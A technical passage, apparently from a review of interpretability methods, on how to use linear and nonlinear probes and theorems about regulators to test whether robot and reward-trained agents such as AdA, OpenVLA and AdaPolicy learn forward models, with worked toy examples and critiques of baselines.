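The third system, DeepMind's AdA, learned from rewards to carry out a very wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It keeps a record of the past few hundred time steps, including its own actions, and one of its training objectives was to predict future actions, values and rewards. Butlin and colleagues thought it the most likely of the three to meet their standard. They still had doubts, because success in its tasks depends mainly on finding a good strategy, and its body is much simpler than the rodent's.

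AdA is a poor test of whether prediction arises without being a training objective, because prediction was one of its objectives. That objective also doesn't amount to a forward model, because it doesn't include predicting the next state.

Butlin and colleagues could identify which systems were capable of learning a forward model and might have benefited from one. But they note that it is often unclear what a network's intermediate layers represent. Reviewing an agent's design is a good way to rule out weak candidates before training a probe.

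### What the theorems about regulators prove

In the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, "model" means something weaker than a forward model, or at least different from one. These two well-known results therefore don't make the search for a forward model unnecessary, although their names suggest that every successful controller contains a model.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in some state s and a regulator that responds with an action r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal in their sense if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

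H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as low as possible. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule r = h(s), which assigns one action to each state.

To prove this, suppose that in the same state, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the result, which gives the rule h.

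But a rule that assigns an action to each state is a policy. A heating system that turns on when the room is cold and off when it is warm follows such a rule, and it doesn't need to predict the room's next temperature. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that a regulator that copied its input to its output could count as a model of a very complex system. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state. Conant and Ashby pointed out that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, because they are unnecessarily complicated. Training by reward does not ensure that a large neural network will be as simple as possible.

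Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that applies to every good regulator, at the price of a weaker conclusion. Suppose an agent and its environment start in some set R of joint states and never leave it, and that every state in R counts as good. For each internal state x of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may occur together with x:

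ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The observer can treat this list as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

An example from Virgo and colleagues shows how little the theorem may tell us about an agent. A doorstop works without changing its internal state, so under the theorem it has one permanent belief, that the environment is in one of the acceptable states. The theorem also covers a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. A probe, by contrast, can only read something that varies with the agent's activations.

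*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator must store information about the state of the system. The regulator must decide optimally. It must receive information in at least two stages and carry the first part forward in memory. There must be pressure to keep that memory small, so that it stores no more than it needs. The later information must also be able to present many different decision problems, varied enough that any difference in the probabilities the regulator should assign to the states would sometimes change the best decision. Under these conditions, the memory must hold information equivalent to the probability of every possible state.

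This much stronger result suggests telling the agent its goal late, so that it can't discard information the goal makes irrelevant. But trained networks only roughly meet the proof's conditions, since they are rarely optimal and often have memory to spare. The proof also doesn't show how the memory encodes the probabilities, so a linear probe might not be able to read them. And the probabilities describe the state of the system, not what would follow from each possible action.

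The internal model principle comes from control theory and deals with disturbances. Suppose a current pushes the toy hand 1 cm to the right on one step, 1 cm to the left on the next, and so on forever. To keep the hand still, the controller has to push the opposite way each time. Once the hand is still, its position no longer gives information about the current, so the controller has to produce the alternating pushes by itself, which requires something inside it to alternate in step with the current.

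*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the general result. The controller must eventually bring the system into its target states and keep it there. Once the system is there, the controller must run without reacting to the body. This assumption fails for a controller that has to keep correcting for random noise. The standard version also assumes that, after everything has settled, each state of the disturbance occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to justify in practice. If all the assumptions hold, the controller's states follow a simplified copy of the disturbance's states.

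So the principle can show that a controller tracks a disturbance, but not that it can predict the effects of its own commands, let alone commands it would never send. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that "model" here means a mapping between two systems that an outside observer describes. It need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) gives a condition, called sufficiency, under which a robot's internal system comes to have the same structure as its environment. The condition is closely related to minimising surprise, which means keeping the robot's inputs as close as possible to what it expects. An agent trained only for reward is not trained to minimise surprise, so an experimenter would first have to show that it meets the condition. A theorem by Richens and colleagues is more directly relevant to forward models, but it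 concerns agents that can reach a wide range of goals.

### A procedure for choosing a test case

1. Try to solve the task without prediction. Train a network without memory, and a simple policy such as the weighted sum that balances the pole. If either does as well as the agent, choose a harder task.

2. Delay or hide some observations, including direct measurements of speed and motion. Train separate copies of the agent with different amounts hidden, from none to so much that performance collapses. The copy that sees everything is a useful comparison, because it had the least reason to learn a forward model.

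3. Use a body that responds differently to the same command depending on its posture and speed, and add random pushes from outside. Steady pushes are less useful, since the agent can correct for them with a running total of its errors.

4. Make sure that the agent could learn a forward model. It needs access to its recent commands, through its inputs or its memory, and it needs to experience the effects of its own actions during training. Check which parts of the network the training for better actions can change.

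5. Leave out any training objective that rewards prediction, including prediction of future rewards or observations, if the question is whether a forward model can arise without one. An estimate of total future reward is hard to avoid in many reward-trained agents, so record which layers it shapes.

6. If the agent has several possible goals, reveal the goal only after it has seen part of the situation. This gives it a reason to remember more than a single goal requires.

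7. Choose a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. The experimenter can then execute several candidate actions from that state and compare each true result with what the probe reads.

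## Recording the agent and training the probe

After choosing an agent and a task, an experimenter has to decide what to record, what the probe should predict and how to score the probe. A poor choice on any of these can make a network appear to predict more or less than it does. Molinari and colleagues made most of these choices when they probed OpenVLA, so their study is a good one to follow step by step.

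*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a network that takes one camera image and a written instruction, and outputs a command of seven numbers to move a robot arm. Two image encoders turn the image into features, and a language model, Llama 2, turns these features and the instruction into the command. The developers trained the network by imitation on 970,000 demonstrations, without any reward. Molinari and colleagues call this "policy-based reinforcement learning" in their abstract because they count imitation as a special case of it.

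OpenVLA had no objective for predicting the next image, so it is model-free. But it is a doubtful place to look for a forward model, because it has no memory and doesn't receive its previous commands. It therefore can't use those commands to make up for late or missing observations.

### Recording activations and true states

For every time step, the experimenter needs the network's activations, the action and the true state of the environment. The experimenter can often save the network's inputs and compute the activations later. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) did this for four robot policies by feeding each saved input to the frozen network and storing the activations of each layer. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes the same procedure for recorded robot trajectories. A recurrent network must receive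 each episode in order from the beginning, because its activations also depend on earlier steps.

A simulator gives the true positions and velocities exactly, while on a physical robot the experimenter has to estimate them with cameras or other sensors. In either case, if the state record lags the camera by one step, the state labelled "next" is already visible in the current image, and a probe can read it even if the agent predicts nothing. *La-JEPA* (2026), which describes a robot policy, pairs each image with the arm's state at the same step. The researchers also replayed 2,000 recorded demonstrations in their simulator and kept the 1,777 that still succeeded. In a newer version of the simulator, a bowl slips out of place at the start of one task, so the version is worth recording too.

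Molinari and colleagues used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They took 100 from each of four groups of tasks, for a total of 66,931 steps, or about 167 per episode. They do not state whether OpenVLA or a demonstrator controlled the arm, but the episode lengths suggest a demonstrator. The 1,693 demonstrations listed in Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation average about 162 steps. A failed attempt runs until the step limit, which *La-JEPA* gives as 220, 280, 300 or 520 steps depending on the group. A network that often failed would therefore have produced much longer episodes.

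If this inference is right, the probes learned to decode from OpenVLA's activations the change that followed a demonstrator's action. OpenVLA was trained to imitate demonstrators, so its own command would often have been similar, but the demonstrator's action caused the recorded change. Whoever controlled the arm, the data contain only one action per state, so they can't show whether the activations predict the effect of an action or only reflect what usually happens next from that state.

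### Choosing the target

The most direct target is the state in physical coordinates, such as the position of the gripper in centimetres. This makes the size of an error easy to interpret and lets the experimenter compare different networks on the same target. If only images are available, the target can be an object's position in the image, in pixels, although this barely captures movement towards the camera. The target can also be a set of facts. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) used probes on OpenVLA to read facts about the present: 224 about objects, such as whether one was on top of another, and 12 about what the arm had grasped or should move towards.

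Molinari and colleagues chose the network's own embedding of the image as the state. This requires no labels, and they reason that the embedding is how the network represents its environment. But an embedding can also change with shadows or other details that don't matter for the task, so we can't tell from an R² of 0.5 whether the probe predicted the gripper's movement or something else in the picture.

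Whatever the state is, the next one usually resembles it. Suppose a hand's position has a variance of 25 cm² over a recording, and its movement in a single step averages zero with a variance of 0.25 cm². A probe that gives the present position as its prediction of the next one scores

R² = 1 − 0.25/25 = 0.99

If the target is the state change, as in the OpenVLA study, the same probe in effect predicts no movement, and its R² is 0.

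However, a probe can also use a shortcut to predict the state change at long horizons. Suppose the horizon is so long that the hand's future position is unrelated to its present one. A hand that is now far to the right will probably end up further left, because most positions are further left. The probe can therefore predict the change as the average position minus the present position. The change has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50 cm² and the errors have a variance of 25 cm², so R² is 0.5. The probe needs only the present state to reach this score, and no information about where this particular hand is going.

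An R² above zero does not by itself show that the activations contain a prediction, although Molinari and colleagues treat it as a test of predictive power. It needs to be compared with the R² of a probe that receives only the present state. For example, if the present-state probe reaches an R² of 0.5 and a probe on the activations reaches 0.6, the second has removed a fifth of the error left by the first.

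### Choosing the horizon

Molinari and colleagues tried horizons of up to 30 steps because a robot's action may take time to have a visible effect. They also found that most of the change in the embedding over a single step was noise, and that the signal grew with the horizon.

A made-up case shows how strongly this affects R². A hand moves at a steady speed within each episode, and its movement per step has a variance of 1 across episodes. Each measurement of its position has random noise with a variance of 2, so the difference between two measurements has noise with a variance of 4. Over K steps the true movement has a variance of K², and a probe that predicts it perfectly scores

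R² = K² / (K² + 4)

This is 0.2 at one step, 0.69 at three and 0.96 at ten. A low score at one step can therefore be due to a noisy target, and a higher score at ten steps doesn't mean that the network encodes more information about the distant future.

Long horizons pose a more basic problem for a forward model, because the change over 30 steps depends on 30 commands, and a network that predicted it would also have to anticipate the 29 commands after the current one. With on-policy data or demonstrations, a good score at 30 steps may mostly reflect how regular the behaviour is. One step is the cleanest test if the measurements are accurate enough. If they aren't, the experimenter can use the shortest horizon at which the effect of a command can be distinguished from the noise.

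Long horizons also leave less data, because the last K steps of an episode have no target. With K = 30, 400 episodes lose 12,000 of their 66,931 steps. Molinari and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond 30 steps, and R² fell after about 100.

### Layers, pooling and the type of probe

Molinari and colleagues recorded activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 of OpenVLA's language model. Probes take little compute compared with the network, so an experimenter can test every layer. The study of symbolic states trained two probes on each of 33 sets of activations. An experimenter who compares more layers needs separate validation data to pick the best one, because the highest of many test scores will be high partly by luck.

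Each layer holds 4,096 numbers for every position in its input. The image alone takes up 256 positions, so storing one layer for the whole recording would take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Molinari and colleagues averaged the activations over the positions (mean pooling), which reduces this to about half a gigabyte.

Mean pooling discards much of the information about where things are. For example, an image might have only two positions and a feature that responds to mugs. With a mug on the left, the feature's values are 1 and 0. After the arm moves the mug to the right, they are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 both times, so a state change calculated from the averages is zero. Real features also depend on their position and surroundings, so some trace of the movement remains in the average, but a probe can't recover the information that averaging removes.

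Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured how pooling activations across positions affects a robot's performance. They trained sparse autoencoders, which encode activations as a small number of active features and then reconstruct the activations, and ran robot policies on the reconstructions. The policy π0.5 succeeded 96% of the time with its original activations and 94% with reconstructions made separately for each position. With autoencoders trained on pooled activations, it succeeded 8% of the time, even though the reconstructions had an R² above 0.95. On another policy, X-VLA, pooling worked better than separate reconstruction, so the effect of pooling depends on the network.

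Buurmeijer and colleagues could still read the current state from pooled activations in four policies, generally more accurately than they could read the actions. But when probing for predictions of where an object will go, it is safer to keep the positions separate, or at least to average within each of several regions of the image instead of across all of it.

For the probe itself, Molinari and colleagues used a linear model and a network with two layers. They fitted the linear one by Lasso regression, which minimises

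sum of squared errors + λ × sum of |w|

where w are the probe's weights and λ sets the penalty for large ones. The penalty pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, which matters when a probe has thousands of inputs. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead and has an exact solution, so it needs no training loop. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* describes ridge probes with the same settings and the same test data for every version of a network. Differences in score then come from the activations and not from the probe.

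The linear probe scored higher than the two-layer one in 42 of 48 comparisons. Its advantage was significant at the 95% confidence level in 13 of them, and the two-layer probe was never significantly better. Molinari and colleagues take this as some evidence that the network encodes the information linearly. But they acknowledge that 400 episodes may be too few for the larger probe, whose first layer alone has more than 33 million weights. The comparison may only show which probe is easier to train on this much data.

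### Splitting the data and scoring the probe

Neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical. At a horizon of 30, their targets also overlap, since the changes from step 100 to 130 and from step 101 to 131 share 29 of their 30 movements. If an experimenter assigns steps at random to training and testing, most test steps have a close neighbour in the training data, and a probe can do well by memorising. The experimenter should therefore assign each whole episode to either the training set or the test set.

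Molinari and colleagues split their data in chronological order, with 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They do not say whether the boundaries fell between episodes. If they divided one long sequence of episodes, only the few episodes at the boundaries could leak into the test. If they divided each episode, every test segment would come from an episode also used in training, and the test would cover only the ends of tasks.

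The uncertainty estimate for R² has to account for the same overlap. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data and recomputing R². Resampling single steps would treat near-copies as independent evidence, so Molinari and colleagues resampled blocks of consecutive steps. Each block's length was the cube root of the number of steps, which is about 13 for a test set of 2,500. This is shorter than the 30-step horizon and much shorter than an episode, so their margins of error are probably too small. Resampling whole episodes would be better, and would also show how much the result depends on a few episodes.

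### What the probes found in OpenVLA

The table gives the test R² of the best probe for each group of tasks. The reported standard errors range from about 0.004 to 0.018.

| Group of tasks | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

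A probe could score well at 30 steps by decoding only the present state, so the high scores there are less informative than the comparison with probes trained on the embeddings. The best probe with access to the activations beat the best embedding probe for every group of tasks at every horizon, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap.

This comparison shows that the activations make some useful information easier to read than the pooled embeddings do. In 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe received the embeddings as well as the activations, so the activations must have added something. Probes that used activations also had more chances to get the best score, because they could be trained on any of four layers, with or without the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues present the comparison as a way to establish a causal link between the network's computations and a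 world model. It can't establish one, because both probes only measure correlations and the experiment changes nothing inside the network.

The activations may have added a better description of the present. The network's layers combine information from different positions in the image. A layer can turn a mug feature on the left of the image into a number that represents "mug on the left", and this information remains after averaging. The pooled activations would then contain locations that the pooled embeddings had lost, and a probe could use these locations to make its own forecast.

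The pattern across layers fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a forward model. Molinari and colleagues locate the world model in the middle layers, and the best probes at 10 and 30 steps used layers 15 and 22. But at one step, the best probe always used layer 7, the earliest they tested. The worst layer at one step was 30, near the output, where the linear probe had a positive R² in only one of the four groups. A forward model needs the command before it can predict the effect. If the network computes its command in late layers, a prediction that is easiest to read at layer 7 probably doesn't depend on that command. Pooling complicates this argument, because the network produces the command at different positions from those that hold the image.

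Permutation tests also showed that the probes had found a real relation between activations and state changes. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the targets 100 times, so that they no longer matched the activations, and retrained the 123 of 128 probes that had a positive R². None of the retrained probes predicted anything, which gives each original probe a p-value below 0.01. The tests don't show whether the network or the probe turns the activations into state changes. Shuffling individual steps also breaks up the similarity between neighbouring steps, which makes the test easier to pass than one that swaps whole episodes.

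Molinari and colleagues also support their method with a theorem about systems under a fixed policy, where the present state determines the future one. If there are enough activations for a weighted sum of them to approximate any function of the present state, then, given enough data, a weighted sum can also approximate the future state. This explains why a linear probe can succeed. But the theorem holds for any sufficiently rich set of features, even if the network hasn't learned to predict, so it is more a reason for caution than evidence of a world model.

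### The early version and the fine-tuned versions

If training produces a forward model, a less trained network should show weaker signs of one. Molinari and colleagues repeated their tests on an early version of OpenVLA (v01). Probes on the activations often did better than probes on the embeddings, but sometimes did worse. They read this as a hint that the world model emerges as training progresses.

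However, the two networks differ in their components as well as their amount of training. According to the OpenVLA team's model card, v01 uses one image encoder, SigLIP, and the language model Vicuña v1.5. The later version adds a second encoder, DINOv2, and uses Llama 2 as its language model. The probes also had different targets, because each predicted its own network's embeddings. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints from a single training run, using probes that predict the same physical coordinates.

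Fine-tuning OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks also narrowed the gap between activations and embeddings. Molinari and colleagues conclude that training on varied data matters more for a world model than training on a specific task. They may be right, but one would expect a network to predict an environment better after training in it. Fine-tuning may instead have improved the embeddings, which would raise the baseline even if the later layers predicted just as well as before.

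### The proposal to veto actions

To let a person veto a robot's actions, Molinari and colleagues would pass the probe's prediction to a sparse autoencoder, which would translate it into features the person can recognise. If the robot were about to pick up a mug, the mug feature might fade on the table and appear at the gripper. They say this might be valuable in surgical assistance.

They did not train the autoencoder or test any vetoes. They note that pooling is an obstacle because a pooled prediction can't show where in the image a feature will change. They also hoped to build on autoencoder features already found in the image encoder CLIP, which they believed OpenVLA uses, but OpenVLA uses SigLIP and DINOv2. A veto is most important when the robot is about to do something unusual, but probes trained and tested only on usual behaviour may still predict the usual outcome.

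### AdaPolicy and the future position of objects

*AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that is easier to interpret. Its robot policies output a block of 8 or 32 actions at a time. An early part of the network compresses the image and the arm's own state into a "condition state", which the action head turns into a block of actions and an "evolved state". A second action head must produce the following block from the evolved state alone, without a new image. The researchers use the second head's errors to adjust the first part of the network, and discard that head after training.

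This training never compares a predicted observation with a real one, but it does reward anticipation, because the right actions for the next block depend on where things will be by then. AdaPolicy is therefore a less clean test than OpenVLA of whether prediction appears when training doesn't encourage it. The baseline, which is the same policy without the second head, is a cleaner test.

Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict where an object would be in the image. The probes predicted positions 16, 32 and 48 steps ahead on a block-stacking task from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, and 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead on ten tasks from another benchmark, MetaWorld. They split the data by episode, and the stacking task had 30 episodes for training and 20 for testing. They also removed segments in which the object stayed still, since a probe could have solved these by copying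 the present position.

Removing still segments only partly solves the problem. When an object moves slowly, its present position remains a good guess at its future position, so training the probe to predict the change in state would work better. Removing still segments also means that the test doesn't measure whether the network encodes if the object will move at all.

To test whether anticipation has to come from future observations, Yang and colleagues trained another variant with explicit future supervision, in which an extra decoder was trained to match features of the image at the end of the current block, using the evolved state as input. A further variant produced twice as many actions at once. The table gives the average probe error on the evolved state and the policies' success on all 50 MetaWorld tasks.

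| Training | Error on block stacking (pixels) | Error on MetaWorld (pixels) | MetaWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.76 | 2.67 | 67.8% |
| Baseline with future features | 14.07 | 2.55 | 68.8% |
| Baseline with double-length blocks | 14.06 | 2.73 | 74.3% |
| AdaPolicy | 9.45 | 2.48 | 81.2% |

AdaPolicy's error is 40% below the baseline's on block stacking and 7% below it on MetaWorld. This advantage comes from the longer horizons. At 48 steps on block stacking, the errors were 17.62 pixels for the baseline, 16.11 with future features and 9.44 for AdaPolicy. At 4 steps on MetaWorld, AdaPolicy's error was slightly higher than the baseline's, at 1.43 pixels against 1.33.

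Surprisingly, training on future images left the future less readable than training on future actions. Yang and colleagues argue that features of future images include much that is irrelevant to control. The extra decoder may also have done part of the predicting, leaving less for a linear probe to find in the evolved state. Explicit supervision also does not ensure that a policy uses what it learns. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that, in a policy trained to predict the future, the part that chose actions used the predictive information only weakly.

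The probe scores don't follow the success rates closely either. Doubling the length of the blocks raised success on MetaWorld from 67.8% to 74.3% but also slightly increased the probe's error. Adding future features reduced the error but raised success by only one percentage point. On ten RoboTwin tasks, future features raised success more, from 63.8% to 69.8%. AdaPolicy reached 72.4% on the same tasks.

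Comparing policies that share an architecture and training data is a better design than comparing one network's activations with its pooled embeddings. All the policies faced the same probe and task, so the differences must come from what training did to the activations. Errors in pixels are also easy to picture, but it is hard to tell how good 9.45 pixels is because Yang and colleagues report neither R² nor the error of a simple guess, such as assuming that the object stays where it is. Their margins reflect variation over three random seeds and don't show how much the result would change with a different set of 20 test episodes.

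Much of AdaPolicy's advantage was already present in the condition state, which the network computes before it produces any actions. On block stacking, the error at that state was 10.20 pixels for AdaPolicy and 16.38 for the baseline. The action head then reduced the error by nearly the same amount in both, 0.75 pixels in AdaPolicy and 0.62 in the baseline. Yang and colleagues nevertheless emphasise AdaPolicy's reduction as a sign that their training organises information about the future.

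A readout of the condition state can't depend on which actions the policy later produces. A readout of the evolved state could, because the action head combines the condition state with the actions. But Yang and colleagues fed the head pure noise instead of actions when recording the evolved state, to keep the recorded actions from leaking into the readout. This was a sensible precaution, and it means the probes measured how well the policy's internal states predict the usual course of a task. A forward model's predictions must vary with the actions, so finding one requires a probe whose readout depends on the action sequence as well as the current state, like the one defined in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

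## Checking that the agent, and not the probe, makes the prediction

A probe can predict the next state correctly even when the agent predicts nothing. The probe may compute that state itself from quantities the network only stores, or it may have learned how the agent usually behaves. A small example shows how each of these can happen and which comparisons detect it.

### A cart with a reversible motor

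A cart moves along a track. At each step its motor receives a command a. A switch s, which the agent can see, is either +1 or −1, and at −1 the motor runs backwards. The next position is

x' = x + s·a

so the state change is s·a. To begin with, an experimenter picks the commands at random. Position, switch and command are independent and average zero. The position has a variance of 1 and the command a variance of 0.25.

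Since s² is always 1, s·a has the same variance as a, and the next position has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. As with the hand in the previous section, a probe that just repeats the present position still scores well on the next one:

R² = 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8

For the state change, it scores 0.

A linear probe that reads x, s and a also scores 0 for the change. A positive command moves the cart right half the time and left the other half, so the command is uncorrelated with the movement. The average of (s·a)·a is the average of s times the average of a², which is 0. The averages of (s·a)·s and (s·a)·x are also 0, so the best weights are all zero.

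However, if one of the network's activations holds the product s·a, the linear probe can give that activation a weight of 1 and get a perfect score of 1. The toy hand in the earlier sections couldn't show this contrast, because its position changes by exactly the command, and a linear probe can always add the command to the position.

A nonlinear probe removes the contrast again. As long as the command is never larger than 1 in size,

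s·a = |a + s| − 1

A probe with two hidden units can itself multiply s and a, so it scores 1 even if the network holds only s and a.

### How a habit passes for a prediction

Now let the agent drive by its own rule, a = −0.5·s·x, which halves the distance to the middle of the track whichever way the switch is set. Each trial starts from a new random position, so x still has a variance of 1 and a still has a variance of 0.25. But the state change is now

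s·a = −0.5·s²·x = −0.5x

and a linear probe that reads only x predicts it perfectly. The agent needs x and s to choose its command, and nothing in it works out where the cart will go. An experimenter with only on-policy data would find a flawless "forward model" in an agent that has none.

| What the probe reads | Probe | R² for the change, random commands | R² for the change, agent's own commands |
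|---|---|---|---|
| x | linear | 0 | 1 |
| x, s and a | linear | 0 | 1 |
| x, s and a | nonlinear | 1 | 1 |
| activations that include x and s·a | linear | 1 | 1 |

The last column does not distinguish these cases. The problem appears when we test the on-policy probe on random commands without retraining it. The probe still predicts −0.5x, so its error is s·a + 0.5x, with a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. That is twice the variance of the change itself, so R² is 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1.

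Giving the probe the agent's action as an input does not solve this, because the action is a clue about the state. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 and hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, so always hugging earns 0.25 on average. Suppose the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run away from grizzlies. A model trained on this experience, and given only the actions, predicts a reward close to 1 for a hug, because a hug usually meant a teddy. An agent that planned with this model would visit the forest even if staying at home earned 0.6, although the best behaviour in the forest, hugging teddies and running away from grizzlies, earns only 0.5 on average.

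Rezende and colleagues trace the error to any information that the policy uses and the model lacks. A probe can make the same error whenever it receives the agent's action but only part of what the agent saw.

### Baselines from the input and the true state

The simplest controls are further probes, trained on quantities that the agent's network had no part in computing.

A probe trained on the raw input shows whether the future state can be predicted without the agent's computation. This probe should receive everything the network could have used, including recent inputs if the network is recurrent. The embedding baseline in the OpenVLA study is a weaker version of this control, because pooling had already removed some of the information.

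A probe on the true current state can detect when the agent's habits make the change predictable. When the agent drives the cart, this probe scores 1, so the activations can't improve on it. But the baseline needs to be flexible. A worse agent might ignore the switch and always command a = −0.5x. The change is then −0.5·s·x, which the current state fully determines, but a linear probe on x and s scores 0. An experimenter using only that linear probe would wrongly conclude that predicting the change requires information beyond the current state. It is therefore best to make this baseline as powerful as the data allow, while keeping the probe on the activations simple.

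It is worth training two probes on the true state and the action. A flexible probe shows how predictable the change is, and its score may be well below 1 in a world with random gusts. A probe of the same type as the one on the activations shows how much of the change that type of probe can compute from the state and action alone. For the cart under random commands, the flexible probe scores 1 and the linear probe scores 0, which leaves a wide gap in which a linear probe on the activations could show that the network contributed to the prediction.

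### Shuffled targets and control tasks

Shuffling the targets, as in the permutation tests on OpenVLA, guards against memorising and against errors that leak test data into training. It doesn't detect either of the cart's false positives, because the nonlinear probe that multiplies s and a and the probe that reads the agent's habit both fail on shuffled targets, as a probe of a real prediction would.

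Shuffling labels only within groups of similar states can test whether a probe relies on a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often than patching in late ones, so a probe could do well just by reading how far along the chain a state lies. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 probes at the layers examined in the main text beat this control.

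The equivalent for an agent is to shuffle state changes only among steps with nearly the same current state. When the agent drives the cart, steps with the same x have the same change, so the shuffle alters nothing and the probe still scores 1, which shows that it needed only the current state. Under random commands, the same shuffle lowers the score of a probe that reads s·a to 0.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test of how easily a probe memorises. It studies the language model ELMo with probes that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy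 on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and became much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity in some cases. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

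Selectivity is harder to interpret when the question is whether the network or the probe did a calculation. Suppose the cart's motor accepts only the commands 0.5 and −0.5, so that there are four combinations of switch and command, and a control task gives each one a random target. A nonlinear probe on s and a can learn any four targets, so its selectivity is 0, which correctly indicates that the probe could be doing the calculation. But a linear probe also has a selectivity of 0 when the network itself has computed s·a, because the probe can fit any four targets using a constant and weights on s, a and s·a.

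*Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. One of its probes reached 74% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test had suggested the opposite.

A probe can also have high selectivity when it computes the target itself, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. If the cart's commands can take any value and every step gets its own random target, the nonlinear probe fails the control completely but still scores 1 on the real task by multiplying s and a itself. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe on a language model had the right answer among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, against 35% for the control. The test inputs were all new to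 the probe, so memorising can't explain the gap, but the probe may have computed some of the answers from other information in the activations.

### Untrained networks

The cart may not be a clean test. A linear probe cannot multiply s and a, but it may recover their product from a layer that never learned to compute it. A wide layer with random weights computes many different sums of s and a and applies a nonlinear function to each. A linear probe can combine the results into something very close to the product, |a + s| − 1. In effect, a linear probe on a wide layer is a nonlinear probe on that layer's input.

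Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how wide an untrained network has to be for linear probes to recover hidden numbers from it. They scrambled two numbers into 256 random waves and fed the waves to a small untrained network. The probes recovered both numbers with an R² close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, which is far narrower than a layer of OpenVLA.

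Probes have also done well on other untrained networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that random layers alone cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes two networks in which linear probes were perfect before training and after every round of it, so their scores could not reflect anything the networks learned.

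The control is to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the agent. The copy should receive the inputs recorded from the trained agent, because it would otherwise behave differently and produce different data for the probes. Li and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with a random function when a network's input and activations differ greatly in size.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) applied this control to a policy trained by reward to build molecules. Linear probes on the trained network predicted a molecule's size with an R² of 0.996 and its drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586. Probes on an untrained network with the same architecture came within 0.036 of the trained network's score for all eleven properties, and reached 0.581 for drug-likeness. Shuffling the labels had not revealed this problem, because probes with shuffled labels stayed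 at chance. Training had changed the policy, which could now produce high-reward molecules, but the probes could not detect what had changed. The study used only one random initialisation. Using several would show how much untrained scores vary.

Some probes do recover more from a trained network than from a randomised one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) looked for the board state in a network trained to continue games of Othello. Replacing linear probes with nonlinear ones greatly reduced the error on the trained networks, but on a randomised network the error stayed at about 26%. Training a network on prediction does not guarantee such a difference. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) studied recurrent networks trained to predict their next latent state. Features outside the training objective became easier to read than in an untrained network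 only when the networks were also trained to make other features readable by a linear probe.

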